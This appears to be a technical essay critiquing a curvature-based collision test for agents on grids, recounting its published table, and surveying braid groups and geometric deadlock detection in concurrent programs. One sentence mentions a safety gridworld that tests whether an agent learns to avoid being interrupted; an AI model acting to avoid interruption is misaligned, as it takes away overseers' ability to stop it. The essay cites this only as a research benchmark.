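Rotations and reflections give the other versions. In the knight's-move pattern, Bob can dance instead of Alice, using the block (2, 1), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 0), and Alice can interrupt him by stepping right into (1, 0). In general, two agents a knight's move apart occupy opposite corners of a 2×3 block. The state fails Gromov's test if both middle cells of that block and at least one of its other two corners are empty. If both of those corners are occupied, neither agent can dance in the block, and this pair causes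 no failure. A wall has the same effect as an occupied cell.

Agents two diagonal steps apart need the five cells marked in the right-hand picture to be empty. The remaining two corners of the 3×3 block may hold other agents, since neither dance uses them.

### A test that needs no complex

Because the theorem describes every failure by positions on the grid, a program can find them without building the complex or computing a link. For each agent, the program looks at the eight cells a knight's move away and the four cells two diagonal steps away. If one of these holds another agent, the program checks whether the cells between them are empty.

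The complex of a 10×10 room with 50 agents is too large to store, but a program can check any state without it. The room has only 288 pairs of cells a knight's move apart and 128 pairs two diagonal steps apart, so the program can check all 416. Searching outwards from each agent takes at most 50 × 12 = 600 lookups and counts each pair of agents twice.

OIST's article also suggests using the failures to study a system that has already learned to avoid collisions. A researcher could record the states it visits and see where these patterns appear. The article stresses that a pattern marks the moment before a collision, not the collision itself. In the knight's-move example, Alice and Bob are safe if they move one at a time and each checks that the next cell is empty, but they could collide if Alice commits to moving right and then up while Bob steps into (1, 1) and stays there.

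### A lookahead of four moves

Agents a knight's move apart are three moves from each other, and agents two diagonal steps apart are four. An agent that can see every other agent within four moves can therefore detect every pattern it is part of. Burns and Tang give this same lookahead of four moves.

The hollow cubes give the same numbers. A knight's move creates a three-dimensional hollow cube from one dance and one step, and the missing corner is three moves from the current state. Two diagonal steps create a four-dimensional hollow cube from two dances, and the missing corner is four moves away. No failure involves more than two dances, so the maximum distance is four moves.

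Simple counting in the first section gave the same distance for two agents that each commit to two steps at a time, so a designer who needs only a viewing distance can get it without any geometry. The theorem also lists the positions within that distance where curvature appears, but it identifies only meetings at the far corner of a dance, and agents can collide in other ways.

### Experiments in a 3×3 room

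For the preprint, Burns and Tang wrote a program that builds the modified complex and ran it on a 3×3 room with every number of agents from 0 to 9. The table shows their results, and its last column gives a recount of the share of states that pass Gromov's test. The table gives dances and commuting moves as numbers of filled squares. Failures are sets of three or four pairwise connected points that do not span a filled simplex.

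| Agents | States | Dances | Commuting moves | Failures | States that pass | States that pass, recounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 36 | 20 | 44 | 32 | 78% | 72% |
| 3 | 84 | 40 | 220 | 184 | 62% | 57% |
| 4 | 126 | 40 | 440 | 288 | 65% | 64% |
| 5 | 126 | 20 | 440 | 152 | 68% | 68% |
| 6 | 84 | 4 | 220 | 16 | 86% | 86% |
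| 7 | 36 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The numbers of squares are easy to check. A dance needs a 2×2 block containing exactly one agent. The room has four such blocks, and the other agents can stand anywhere in the remaining five cells, so two agents give 4 × 5 = 20 dances. The number of commuting moves stays the same when agents and empty cells are exchanged, because a move swaps an agent with an empty cell. Two agents and seven agents therefore both give 44.

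The share of passing states is lowest with three agents and rises as more are added, because they have less space to dance. With six agents, only three cells are empty, and an agent can dance only if all three are in its block. With seven or more, no agent can dance. The modified complex is then identical to the original, so every state passes and the room appears perfectly safe, though mainly because the agents can hardly move.

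The figures for two, three and four agents don't agree with the theorem. Of the 36 states with two agents, eight have the agents a knight's move apart and two have them in opposite corners (see the first section). Nothing else is in the room to block a dance, so these ten states should fail and the other 26, or 72 per cent, should pass. The preprint reports 78 per cent, or 28 states, which means it counts the two opposite-corner states as passing.

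The failure count supports the same conclusion. With Alice at (0, 0) and Bob at (2, 1), Alice can move right or up, and Bob can move left, down or up. The link contains two empty triangles: Alice's two moves with Bob's step left, and Bob's steps left and down with Alice's step right. It also contains two unfilled sets of four points, each formed by Alice's two moves, Bob's step left, and either his step down or his step up. Each of the eight states with a knight's move therefore has four failures, and the total of 32 matches the preprint. The two states with agents in opposite corners should add one empty tetrahedron each, for a total of 34.

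The same omission explains the other two discrepancies. With three agents, the four states with every agent in a corner each contain one pair of opposite corners and no knight's move. So 48 of the 84 states should pass instead of 52, and there should be 188 failures instead of 184. With four agents, only the state with every corner occupied changes. It adds two empty tetrahedra, which brings the total to 290, and 81 of the 126 states pass instead of 82. The remaining rows stay the same because the pattern with two diagonal steps needs five empty cells, and five or more agents leave at most four.

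The program may find unfilled triangles first and then look for larger unfilled sets that contain them. This is a guess, but it fits all the printed totals. Such a search would miss the tetrahedron for opposite corners, because all its faces are filled. Whatever the cause, the error is in the count, not the theorem, whose proof covers both patterns. But a user who relied on the program to flag dangerous states would get no warning for agents in opposite corners.

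The preprint's abstract states that the failures occur exactly where dangerous or undesirable states appear. In the journal version's abstract, Burns and Tang limit this claim to rooms that contain only agents, which is the case the theorem covers.

### Braids

Burns and Tang filled in the dances so that the complex would keep the holes that come from agents winding around each other. They also state a conjecture, in terms of *braids*, about how well this works in large rooms.

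If we plot the agents' positions on the floor of the room with time running upwards, each agent traces out a strand. If the agents finish in the same set of cells where they started, perhaps having traded places, the strands form a braid. Two plans give the same braid if we can deform one into the other without any agents touching. Performing one braid after another gives a third, and under this operation the braids on n strands form the *braid group*. For two agents, a braid is a whole number of half turns, positive in one direction and negative in the other.

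A *classifying space* for a group is a connected space whose loops, up to deformation, combine in the same way as the elements of the group, and in which every sphere of dimension two or more can shrink to a point. Burns and Tang conjecture that, in a large enough room, the modified complex for n agents is a classifying space for the braid group on n strands.

For example, the complex for a 2×2 room with two agents consists of two filled squares that touch at two opposite corners, so there is essentially one loop to go around. Each circuit of this loop corresponds to one half turn of the agents around the room.

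The dances introduce positive curvature into the modified complex, so the condition on spheres does not follow automatically, as it would if the curvature were non-positive everywhere. Two results about sliding squares, both of which predate the preprint, are enough to prove it.

The first comes from *Homology of configuration spaces of hard squares in a rectangle* (Alpert, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), which studies n labelled unit squares that slide in a p×q rectangle without overlapping, like the tiles of the 15 Puzzle but free to stop between grid positions. The paper builds a cube complex in which each cube corresponds to an arrangement of n pieces on the grid, and each piece covers one cell, two adjacent cells or a 2×2 block. A one-cell piece is an agent standing still, a two-cell piece is an agent moving, and a 2×2 piece is an agent dancing. The pieces may not overlap, which is Burns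 and Tang's rule that supports must not share a cell, so the two complexes are the same except that here the agents are labelled.

Alpert and colleagues prove that this complex is a *deformation retract* of the space of sliding squares, which means the whole space can shrink continuously onto the complex while the complex stays fixed. An arrangement belongs to the complex if no two squares touch the same grid cell. They push every other arrangement in a straight line to the boundary of its cube, starting with the cubes of highest dimension, and show that no squares overlap on the way. This shrinking preserves all the holes in the space, so the essentially different plans are the same for robots that can stop anywhere on the floor and for agents that jump from cell to cell.

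The second result is a theorem that Plachta published in 2021, as described in *The 15 Puzzle and homological stability in the space direction* (González, Kahle and Wawrykow, 2026). It concerns the space of all arrangements of n sliding squares in a w×h rectangle. The inclusion of this space into the space of arrangements of n separate points in the plane is a *homotopy equivalence* if and only if w and h are both at least n. The two spaces then have the same holes.

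Mathematicians have long known that the space of n separate, unlabelled points in the plane is a classifying space for the braid group. With labels, every agent must return to its own starting place, which gives the smaller group of *pure braids*. Removing the labels doesn't affect the argument, because renaming the agents changes the complex, the space of squares and the space of points in the same way. Together, these results prove the conjecture for n agents in any empty rectangular room with both sides at least n cells long.

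A 3×3 room with three agents meets this condition. Its complex is a classifying space for the braid group on three strands, even though 43 per cent of its states fail Gromov's test. Curvature and holes therefore give a designer different information. Positive curvature marks states from which two agents could soon meet, while holes distinguish plans that wind the agents around each other in different ways.

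*A discrete model for surface configuration spaces* (Wawrykow, 2025) extends this to rooms of other shapes. It builds complexes for points that move on surfaces with at least one handle, such as a doughnut. Moves still combine only when the cells of the surface that different points occupy share no part, including edges and corners. In a gridworld, a doughnut is a room where an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left, and one that leaves at the top comes back at the bottom. The complex has the right holes for up to n agents if the room has n + 1 cells in each direction. Wawrykow credits the result for flat rectangles to Plachta and Alpert and colleagues, whose work already implied the original conjecture. The 2025 paper shows that filling in moves and dances also gives the right space when the room wraps around.

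Many rooms are much fuller than the conjecture allows. In a 10×10 room with 50 agents, the sides are far shorter than 50 cells, so the equivalence with points fails. But it may still hold for holes of low dimension. González and colleagues determine how much empty space is enough for holes of a given dimension k to match those of points in the plane, which bears on a question that Burns and Tang raise about a critical density of agents. If h is the shorter side, the holes match whenever h is at least k + 2 and the number of empty cells is at least

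max{(k + 1)(k + 2), hk + 2}.

The holes here are those that *homology* counts. Homology ignores the order in which a path goes around several loops, so it carries less information than the braid group. In a 10×10 room with 50 empty cells, the condition holds up to k = 4, which requires 42 empty cells, while k = 5 would require 52.

González and colleagues prove that in any room at least three cells wide, six empty cells are enough for the loops (k = 1) to match those of points in the plane. This covers a 10×10 room with up to 94 labelled agents. For k = 0, which concerns whether the agents can reach every arrangement, two empty cells are enough if both sides of the room are at least two cells long. With only one empty cell, as in the 15 Puzzle, the labelled arrangements split into two separate halves, so no sequence of moves can swap only tiles 14 and 15.

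The width of the space matters as well as how much of it is empty. Eight labelled points in the plane have 28 independent loops, one for each pair that can circle each other. Eight labelled agents in a corridor two cells wide and at least eight cells long have 1,218, and a longer corridor does not reduce this number.

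## What the curvature test covers and what it misses

Burns and Tang claim that, in rooms with only agents, Gromov's test fails exactly where there is danger. OIST's article limits this danger to possible collisions between moving agents.

The theorem implies that agents who commit to a manoeuvre without looking could collide from every state that fails the test. But some states from which agents could soon collide pass the test, and the 36 states of the empty 3×3 room with two agents include an example. "Exactly" is therefore inaccurate, because it implies that all such states fail.

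### Fourteen clashes that pass the test

The two agents can step into the same cell at once from 14 states, eight where they are diagonal to each other and six where they are in line. All 14 pass Gromov's test.

If Alice is at (0, 0) and Bob is at (1, 1), the centre of the room, Alice can step right or up, and Bob can step in all four directions. Alice's step right and Bob's step down both use (1, 0), and her step up and his step left both use (0, 1). These two pairs don't commute, so the complex has no squares for them. The other six pairs commute.

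The test fails only if three or more moves are connected in pairs without spanning a filled simplex. Alice can't dance here, because Bob stands in her only 2×2 block, so her two steps are not connected to each other. A triangle must therefore consist of one step by Alice and the two first steps of a dance by Bob. There are four such triangles:

- Alice's step right, with Bob's dance in the upper left or upper right block.
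- Alice's step up, with Bob's dance in the lower right or upper right block.

In each case, Bob's block avoids both cells that Alice uses, so the construction has added a solid cube. The cube fills the triangle, and the state passes the test.

When Alice is at (0, 0) and Bob is at (2, 0), both can step into (1, 0), and those two steps are the only pair that doesn't commute. Both agents can dance, but Alice's dance includes her step right, so only Bob's step up is connected to both of her first steps. Her dance and his step up share no cell, so this triangle is filled, and so is its mirror image. The remaining arrangements of diagonal neighbours and of agents in line work the same way.

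The clash appears in the complex as a missing square. Of the room's 66 pairs of borders, 22 give no square, and each of these corresponds to one possible clash. Each of the eight diagonal states has two such clashes, and each of the six states in line has one. Gromov's test can't detect a missing square because it only checks sets of moves that are already compatible in pairs.

The test misses more in crowded rooms. With seven agents in the 3×3 room, all 36 states pass, yet in each state at least one of the two empty cells has two or more agents next to it, so an immediate clash is always possible. The test misses clashes in the same way in any room with at most two empty cells, because a filled square of the dancing kind does not fit there. Alvarado-Garduño and González (2025) point this out for the equivalent complex of sliding squares in *Square-section braid groups and Higman-Neumann-Neumann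 extensions*.

### The check in two parts

In the ten states that fail, the agents are a knight's move apart or in opposite corners. Every pair of single steps from these states is safe, but a two-step manoeuvre can end in a collision.

The 14 states above pass the test even though they are closer to a collision than the states that fail, so Burns's reading that the failures mark the moment before a collision needs qualifying. If agents move one at a time from opposite corners, any step leaves them a knight's move apart. From Alice at (0, 0) and Bob at (2, 1), four of the five possible steps then lead to one of the 14 immediate-clash states, and the fifth leads back to opposite corners. The failure therefore occurs at least one step before the last chance to stop.

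A designer who wants both warnings needs two checks:

1. Can two agents step into the same cell? If so, their moves don't commute and they could clash immediately.
2. Are two agents in one of the theorem's two patterns? If so, one agent's dance could collide with the other's step or dance.

A state passes both checks if and only if no move or dance available to one agent shares a cell with one available to another. Suppose a move or dance available to Alice overlaps one available to Bob. If any of their first steps overlap, the first check finds the overlap. If none do, the first steps are all connected in pairs but no cube contains them all, and the second check finds this gap. Conversely, both checks give warnings only when there is an overlap.

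### Collisions that both parts miss

Moves and dances don't cover everything an agent might do in two steps. For example, Alice starts at (0, 0) and Bob starts next to her at (1, 0). Alice commits to going up and then right, while Bob steps up and stays there. Both routes looked clear at the start, but both agents end in (1, 1). Neither check gives a warning, because Bob was in the block when Alice planned her route, so her route is not half of a dance.

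The table compares the checks with what can happen if each agent commits to at most two steps and may also wait.

| Relative position | States | Immediate clash possible | Fails Gromov's test | Collision possible within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 12 | No | No | Yes |
| Diagonal neighbours | 8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| In line, one cell between | 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A knight's move apart | 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
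| Opposite corners | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |

All 36 states in this room are dangerous for agents that plan two steps ahead without looking. The curvature test marks 10 of them, and the two checks together mark 24.

In a larger room, the agents can also meet along a straight line. If three empty cells separate them in a row, each can reach the middle cell in two steps without a dance. On open floor, Bob can be in 40 positions within four moves of Alice, and the agents could collide within two steps from all of them. The first check catches eight and the curvature test catches 12, which leaves 20 unmarked. In a corridor one cell wide, no agent can dance, so the curvature test never fails.

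Burns and Tang do not compare their test with other collision checks, and for plain collision avoidance on a grid there seems to be little reason to choose it over a simpler one. A program could list the empty cells that each agent can reach within two steps, at most 12 per agent, and flag any two agents whose lists share a cell. This finds all 40 positions, accounts for walls and other agents, and gives no false alarms if agents may wait. It takes about as much computation as looking up the theorem's 12 positions.

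The geometric test is more useful when a conflict involves several moves and nobody knows in advance what to look for. In the charging station example, any two of the three robots could leave, but not all three, so checking pairs would not have found the problem. In rooms that contain only agents, though, every failure can be traced to two agents, by the theorem.

The curvature test also depends on how a collision is defined. *MatrixWorld* (2023), a platform for pursuit games on grids, lets one agent follow directly behind another, as most route planners do, and lets a ring of agents all move round together. Burns and Tang's agents can do neither. If a warehouse allows robots to follow one another, its state complex needs different generators, and the theorem no longer applies as it stands. MatrixWorld also distinguishes collisions between partners from collisions with an adversary, which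 one side may intend, whereas the curvature test treats all agents alike.

### One agent, and the hazards of the floor

Gromov's test never fails when there is one agent and no objects. One agent contributes at most two connected moves, and an unfilled set needs more than two. The modified complex in this case is a flat sheet.

If one corner of the room holds lava, the complex is flat whether the designer includes the step into the lava as an ordinary reversible move, as if the lava were floor, or leaves the step out, as if the lava were a wall.

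This matters because the journal abstract still offers "guaranteed safety limitations" for "single or multiple agents". Many of the standard problems in safety research involve just one agent. For example, the off-switch environment, one of DeepMind's (2017) safety gridworlds, tests whether an agent learns to avoid being interrupted. *Making progress in Trustworthy AI using DeepMind’s AI Safety Gridworlds* (Ghoor and Shock, 2025) surveys several proposed solutions to such problems. The curvature of an agent-only complex can't help with these problems because the complex has no positive curvature.

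### Objects

Burns and Tang's gridworlds can also contain objects that agents push or pull in a straight line, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Part of the difficulty is deciding which cycles to fill.

A 3×3 room with one agent and one ball has 72 states, 84 edges where the agent steps, and 12 where it pushes or pulls the ball. The agent can do 20 dances, each in a 2×2 block without the ball. Filling only these dances leaves large loops in which the agent moves the ball in a circle. OIST's article calls these loops petals. Taking the ball once around a 2×2 block needs 12 moves: two pushes, two pulls, and eight steps to get into position.

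Nothing in the room blocks this loop, so it looks like another spurious hole of the kind that dances were meant to remove. But Gromov's test applies only to cube complexes, so it doesn't cover a 12-sided patch. Whoever builds the complex has to decide whether to fill the loop made by the ball's tour and, if so, how to build the filling from squares. This choice can change where the curvature appears.

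Objects also create failures outside the theorem's two patterns. Suppose Alice is at (0, 0) in a larger room, with space to dance, and Bob is at (3, 1) with a ball next to him at (2, 1). Bob can push the ball into (1, 1). His push shares no cell with Alice's step right or her step up, but it overlaps her dance at (1, 1), so the link contains an empty triangle. The warning is sensible because the ball could hit her. A program that only checks for agents a knight's move or two diagonal steps apart would miss this failure, so the shortcut can't replace computing the link when there are objects in the room.

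Burns and Tang's model also hides a hazard by letting the agent pull boxes. In the DeepMind box environment, the agent could pull the box back out of the corner, so the irreversible harm is missing from the model before anyone runs a test.

### One-way moves

Burns and Tang propose representing moves that can't be undone with directed complexes, in which an agent can cross some edges in only one direction. A trap would then be an inescapable subcomplex, a part of the space that the agent can enter but never leave.

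The proposal overlaps with the safe set. In the earlier ice corridor, if the lava in cell 5 ends the robot's journey, the icy cell 4 and cell 5 form an inescapable part. They are also the only two cells outside the safe set. More generally, the states outside the safe set form an inescapable part whenever every action has one certain outcome and harmful states have no exit.

An inescapable part of the environment isn't always bad. A one-way door into a room with a charger creates one, but staying there may be fine for the robot. A designer still has to label which traps are bad.

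Uncertain outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose the ice in cell 4 sometimes throws the robot back to cell 3. The robot can now escape from cell 4, so any inescapable part that contains cell 4 must also contain the safe cells. The deletion algorithm still removes cell 4 because it accounts for an opponent, which the directed complex leaves out in this simple form.

The squares and cubes aren't needed for finding traps either. A standard graph algorithm finds every minimal inescapable part in time proportional to the number of states and moves. Higher-dimensional cubes might still save computation by grouping independent moves, but this remains a proposal until someone develops an algorithm that uses them and compares it with the standard one.

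### From a warning to an action

A warning is useful only if an agent can act on it. In the 3×3 room, avoiding every state that fails the test would be a bad response. The ten failing states are exactly those where the agents are three or four moves apart, so a learning program penalized for each failure would be rewarded for keeping the agents within two moves of each other.

Adding the 14 immediate-clash states to the forbidden list doesn't make the idea work. Only the 12 side-by-side states remain, and from any of these, a step by one agent alone leads to a forbidden state. The agents could move only by stepping sideways together.

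A better response is for agents three or four moves apart to take one step each and then check again, since they can't collide in that step. The step may still bring them to a state where both are trying to enter the same cell, and the curvature doesn't determine which should give way. Burns and Tang suggest a detour, but they don't prove that it keeps the agents safe or test it in an experiment.

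*R3R* (2025), a later method for robots that communicate only over a limited range, includes the missing action. It limits how far ahead each robot may plan, depending on its communication range and the distance it must keep from others. This limit guarantees that the whole group stays safe indefinitely, even though robots settle conflicts only with those in range. On a grid, the same reasoning means that agents who commit to k steps must see 2k moves ahead. In experiments on the task that the detour is supposed to solve, the method coordinated more than 100 agents among obstacles without requiring them to act in sync. Deadlocks and unreliable communication remain open problems.

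### What came of the result

Burns and Tang present their work as a proof of concept in simple environments. The uses suggested in OIST's article, such as delivery vehicles, domestic robots and disaster zones, go well beyond what results for a room of identical agents on square cells can support. The abstract of Burns's doctoral thesis (2023) lists safe and efficient group navigation from "purely local geometric information" among the thesis's topics. The curvature test uses only local information, but navigation also needs a rule for choosing moves.

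Little later work appears to apply or extend the safety result. The braids have attracted more interest. *Homotopy-Aware Multi-Agent Path Planning on Plane* (2023) uses braid groups to plan routes for several agents, which it treats as points. Its method uses the holes and does not require curvature.

Topologists have studied the same complex as "sliding squares". *A combinatorial genesis of the right-angled relations in Artin's classical braid groups* (Alvarado-Garduño, González and Kahle, 2025) often considers rooms only two cells wide, where agents have little space to pass. For a fixed number of agents, the group of essentially different loops is the same however long such a room is, provided at least five cells are empty. With five agents and only three empty cells, the group loses one relation, so two exchanges that commute in a longer room no longer do. This partly answers Burns and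 Tang's question about a critical density of agents. Research on the question continues, and *The first homology of square-section braid groups* (2026) studies how large a rectangle must be before squares can perform the braids that points can.

*Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-evolution* (2026) also uses curvature as a risk signal, but it uses Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the distance between two connected points with the average distance needed to move one point's neighbours onto the other's. It applies this to interactions between agents and does not use a grid or cubes. Most of the evidence comes from a synthetic benchmark, and the paper acknowledges that a local measure may miss changes that affect the whole network. Success there would not validate Gromov's test in gridworlds, because both the space and the curvature are different.

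## Finding deadlocks from forbidden regions

In Burns and Tang's gridworlds, two agents that block each other can always back out because every move is reversible, but computer programs often can't. If two programs have each locked a file that the other needs next, both wait forever, which is called a *deadlock*. Raussen (2005) recounts in *Deadlocks and Dihomotopy in Mutual Exclusion Models* that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proposed a geometric way to study such programs in 1968. The same geometry works for robots that reserve cells, and it lets a designer work out which reservations a controller must refuse, while every agent can still move, to prevent a deadlock.

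### Progress as a position

The *PV model* describes each agent by the order in which it claims and releases shared resources. In Dijkstra's notation, Pa means that the agent claims resource a, waiting if necessary, and Va means that it releases a. Each resource has a *capacity*, the number of agents that may hold it at once. A grid cell has capacity 1, and a charging station with two bays has capacity 2.

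Each agent has its own axis, and its coordinate records its progress through its list of actions. *Cut-off Theorems for the PV-Model* (Fajstrup, 2018) numbers the actions 1, 2, 3 and so on, with 0 as the start and the number after the last action as the end. An agent holds a resource between the claim and the release, but not at either of those points. A point in the resulting space gives the progress of all the agents at one moment, and a run is a continuous path along which no coordinate decreases.

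The *forbidden region* contains the points where more agents hold a resource than its capacity allows. It is a union of boxes, and a resource of capacity κ contributes one box for every choice of κ + 1 agents and one holding period for each. The box spans those holding periods on the chosen agents' axes and the full length of every other axis.

### Two agents and two cells

Suppose Alice and Bob each need cells a and b at the same time to do a job. Alice claims a first, and Bob claims b first:

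T1 = Pa Pb Vb Va (Alice)

T2 = Pb Pa Va Vb (Bob)

Alice holds a between 1 and 4, and b between 2 and 3. Bob holds b between 1 and 4, and a between 2 and 3. Both would therefore hold a in the rectangle (1,4) × (2,3) and b in the rectangle (2,3) × (1,4). These rectangles form a cross, and the example is usually called the Swiss flag, as in *Towards Directed Collapsibility* (Belton, Brooks and colleagues, 2019).

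In the diagram, Alice's progress runs from left to right and Bob's from bottom to top, each from 0 to 5. A # marks each forbidden square.

```
  .  .  .  .  .
  .  .  #  R  .
  .  #  #  #  .
  .  U  #  .  .
  .  .  .  .  .
```

At the point (2, 2), Alice holds a and is waiting for b, while Bob holds b and is waiting for a. A step to the right would enter the rectangle for b, and a step up would enter the rectangle for a, so this is a deadlock. The square marked U, (1,2] × (1,2], is the *unsafe region*. A run inside it can go only right or up, and either way it ends at (2, 2). The left and bottom edges of the square are safe. When Alice's coordinate is exactly 1, she has asked for a but does not yet hold it, so Bob can take it and finish.

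The square marked R, [3,4) × [3,4), is *unreachable*. There, Alice still holds a but has finished with b, and Bob still holds b but has finished with a. To get there, Bob would have to finish with a before Alice claimed it, and Alice would have to finish with b before Bob claimed it. These can't both happen in the same run.

The deadlock does not depend on the order of release. If each agent released its cells in the order it claimed them, as a robot driving through would, the rectangles would shift, but the deadlock and the unsafe square would stay where they are.

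### Refusing a claim in time

A program that looks for agents waiting on each other detects the deadlock only at (2, 2), when it is too late to prevent it. A controller that uses the unsafe region can act earlier. It refuses Alice's claim on a while Bob holds b and has not yet held a, and Bob's claim on b while Alice holds a and has not yet held b. At the time of each refusal, the requested cell is free and neither agent is stuck.

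Fajstrup and Raußen (1996), in *Detecting Deadlocks in Concurrent Systems*, prove the guarantee behind this rule, that all the agents reach the end as long as they keep moving and stay out of the unsafe region. A safety bound usually doesn't ensure progress, but here the programs are finite and no agent can go backwards, so a run that never gets stuck must finish.

The rule is also as permissive as possible, because the end can be reached from every point outside the unsafe region. For example, Alice may claim a while Bob still holds b, provided he has finished with a. She will have to wait for b, but only until he releases it.

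Fajstrup and Raußen compute the unsafe region by cutting each agent's axis wherever that agent claims or releases a resource, which divides the space into cells. They then run essentially the deletion algorithm for the safe set, where the harmful states are forbidden cells and deadlocks, and a controller decides which agent moves next. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of agents.

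### Reading deadlocks off the corners

Fajstrup, Goubault and Raussen published a faster algorithm in 1998, which Raussen summarises. It handles whole boxes instead of cells. With n agents, it works as follows:

1. List the forbidden boxes.
2. Choose n of them and compute their intersection. If it is empty, try another choice.
3. Find the lower corner of the intersection. On each axis, its coordinate is the largest of the n boxes' lower bounds. If the corner lies outside the forbidden region, it is a deadlock.
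4. On each axis, find the second-largest lower bound too. The points that lie above the second-largest bound and no higher than the largest, on every axis, form an unsafe block.
5. Add the unsafe block to the list of boxes, and repeat until no new blocks appear.

The algorithm needs n boxes because each of the n agents must have one in front of it. Escape becomes impossible once every agent is past the second-largest lower bound on its axis, because each has then passed the lower bounds of all the chosen boxes except the one that will stop it.

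The lower bounds are 1 and 2 on Alice's axis and 2 and 1 on Bob's. The largest bounds on each axis give the deadlock (2, 2), and the second-largest give (1, 1), the lower corner of the unsafe square.

Repetition matters when one trap leads into another. Suppose the two agents also pass through a cell c:

T1 = Pc Pa Vc Pb Vb Va

T2 = Pb Pc Vc Pa Va Vb

The boxes are now (1,3) × (2,3) for c, (2,6) × (4,5) for a and (4,5) × (1,6) for b. In the first round, the boxes for a and b give a deadlock at (4, 4) and the unsafe block (2,4] × (1,4]. In the second round, this block and the box for c meet in a corner at (2, 2), which adds the block (1,2] × (1,2]. There, Alice holds only c and Bob holds only b, and Alice can still move. But Bob can't have c until she has taken a, and once she has a, they can't avoid the deadlock at (4, 4). A third round finds nothing more.

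A simpler test draws an arrow from one resource to another whenever some agent holds the first while claiming the second. Goubault (2003), in *Some Geometric Perspectives in Concurrency Theory*, explains that a system with no cycle of arrows has no deadlock, but that a system with a cycle may also be free of deadlock. Suppose Alice and Bob must each claim a single permit g before anything else and release it last. The arrows between a and b still form a cycle, but there is no deadlock because only the agent holding g can claim either cell. The geometric algorithm correctly finds no deadlock, because the box for g covers the corner where the deadlock would be, and step 3 rejects that corner. Goubault adds that the arrows can't represent resources that several agents may share.

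### How much work the corners save

Belton and colleagues discuss Dijkstra's classic *dining philosophers* problem. In a version with robots, ten robots stand in a circle with one shared cell between each pair of neighbours. Each robot claims the cell on its right, then the one on its left, and later releases both. If all ten claim their right-hand cells, none of them can continue.

The robots' 40 actions can interleave in about 10³⁴ orders. Cutting the axes gives 5¹⁰ cells, about 9.8 million. Fajstrup and Raußen's paper already contains a shortcut that tests only the cells whose upper corner lies, on every axis, at a box's lower bound or at the end, which leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 candidates. The 1998 algorithm intersects only ten boxes, and their single intersection gives both the deadlock and the unsafe block, (1,2]¹⁰.

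Making many moves between claims doesn't add to the algorithm's work either. If Alice and Bob each made 100 small moves between their two claims, the unsafe square would cover 10,000 joint states, but the algorithm would still find it from one intersection.

Some deadlocks involve only part of the group, because the other agents have already finished. To find these, the algorithm also treats everything beyond the end of each axis as forbidden. For the ten robots, this gives 20 boxes and 184,756 ways to choose ten of them. Only two of these choices have a non-empty intersection, one at the deadlock and one at the finish. A program can abandon a choice as soon as it finds two boxes that don't overlap, but where many boxes overlap, the number of intersections can still grow exponentially.

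### One run for each class

The same picture also reduces the number of runs a designer has to test. Two runs are *dihomotopic* if one can be continuously deformed into the other so that every intermediate path is also a run. In terms of actions, this means repeatedly swapping consecutive actions of different agents, as long as the square between the two orders contains no forbidden points.

Alice's four actions and Bob's four can interleave in 70 orders. Only four of these stay within the capacities and reach the end. They form two classes, one in which Alice uses the cells first and one in which Bob does.

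Mimram and Ulusoy (2021), in *Syntactic Regions for Concurrent Programs*, give a version in which the classes produce different results. The first program sets x to y + 1 while it holds both resources, and the second sets y to x + 2 while it holds both. If x and y start at 0, the final values are x = 1 and y = 3 when the first program goes first, and x = 3 and y = 2 when the second does. All runs within a class produce the same result, so only one run per class needs checking.

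This shortcut covers the result of a run but not all of its intermediate states. If Alice and Bob both walk through a doorway, they may be in it at the same time in one run but not in an equivalent run. To rule this out, a designer must make the doorway a resource of capacity 1. This makes their being in it together a forbidden box and puts the two orders of passing through it into different equivalence classes.

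Mimram and Ulusoy's method covers the allowed region with boxes. All runs between two points of a box are equivalent, so checking one path through it is enough. They compute the boxes directly from the program's text, including its branches and loops, and provide an online prototype. They also cite comparisons with partial-order reduction, an established technique that skips redundant orders of independent actions. The two perform similarly on basic examples, and the geometric method is sometimes better.

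### Testing one position at a time

Counting classes requires knowledge of the whole space, but some obstructions can be detected locally. Belton and colleagues use the *past link* of a joint position, a directed version of the link in Gromov's test that records only the last steps into the position.

They prove that if the past link of every position is connected, then all runs from the start to any given position are equivalent. This condition fails on the Swiss flag. Once we remove the unreachable square, runs can arrive at (4, 4) from the left or from below, but no square joins the two steps, so the past link of (4, 4) is two separate points, one for each class of runs.

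However, a disconnected past link only shows that runs to a point might not be equivalent. If we leave the unreachable square in place, the past link of (3, 4) is also disconnected, because one step arrives from the left and another from the unreachable square below. No run can take the second step, so all runs to (3, 4) are equivalent.

Raussen (2021), in *Connectivity of Spaces of Directed Paths in Geometric Models for Concurrent Computation*, instead tests each position by its *spare capacity*, which is roughly the number of agents that can proceed from it together. A position with spare capacity 0 is a deadlock. If the spare capacity is 1, the runs may split into classes that can give different results. If it is at least 2 at every position that the agents can reach, all runs between the same two positions are equivalent. A computer can calculate this number from the capacities and the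 agents' lists of actions.

Suppose three robots are waiting for a charging station. With one bay, the spare capacity is 1, and the order in which they charge matters. With two bays, the spare capacity is 2, so any two robots can enter together. A series of such overlaps can turn any order into any other, which makes all the orders equivalent. This depends on every robot eventually leaving. If one breaks down in its bay, only one bay is left for the other two, and their order matters again.

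### Why the direction of time matters

If Alice and Bob could undo their claims, one of them could resolve the deadlock at (2, 2) by backing out of the unsafe square and letting the other pass. Reversible moves are a reasonable model of robots with free floor behind them, but a poor model of robots queued in a narrow aisle, where the next robot has already moved up and blocks the way back.

Undirected geometry can't distinguish these cases. The space around the Swiss flag's cross is a flat sheet with a hole, so every position, including the deadlock, passes Gromov's curvature test.

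Direction also changes the number of classes. Goubault compares two pairs of programs that each use a and b separately. Each pair has two forbidden squares, so without direction both spaces are a square with two holes. If both programs use a and then b, the forbidden squares lie along the rising diagonal. Either program can go first at each resource, which gives four classes. If the first program instead uses b and then a, the squares lie along the falling diagonal and there are only three classes. In the missing class, the first program would go first at a and the second would go first at b. This is impossible because each program would have to use its first resource before the other used its own.

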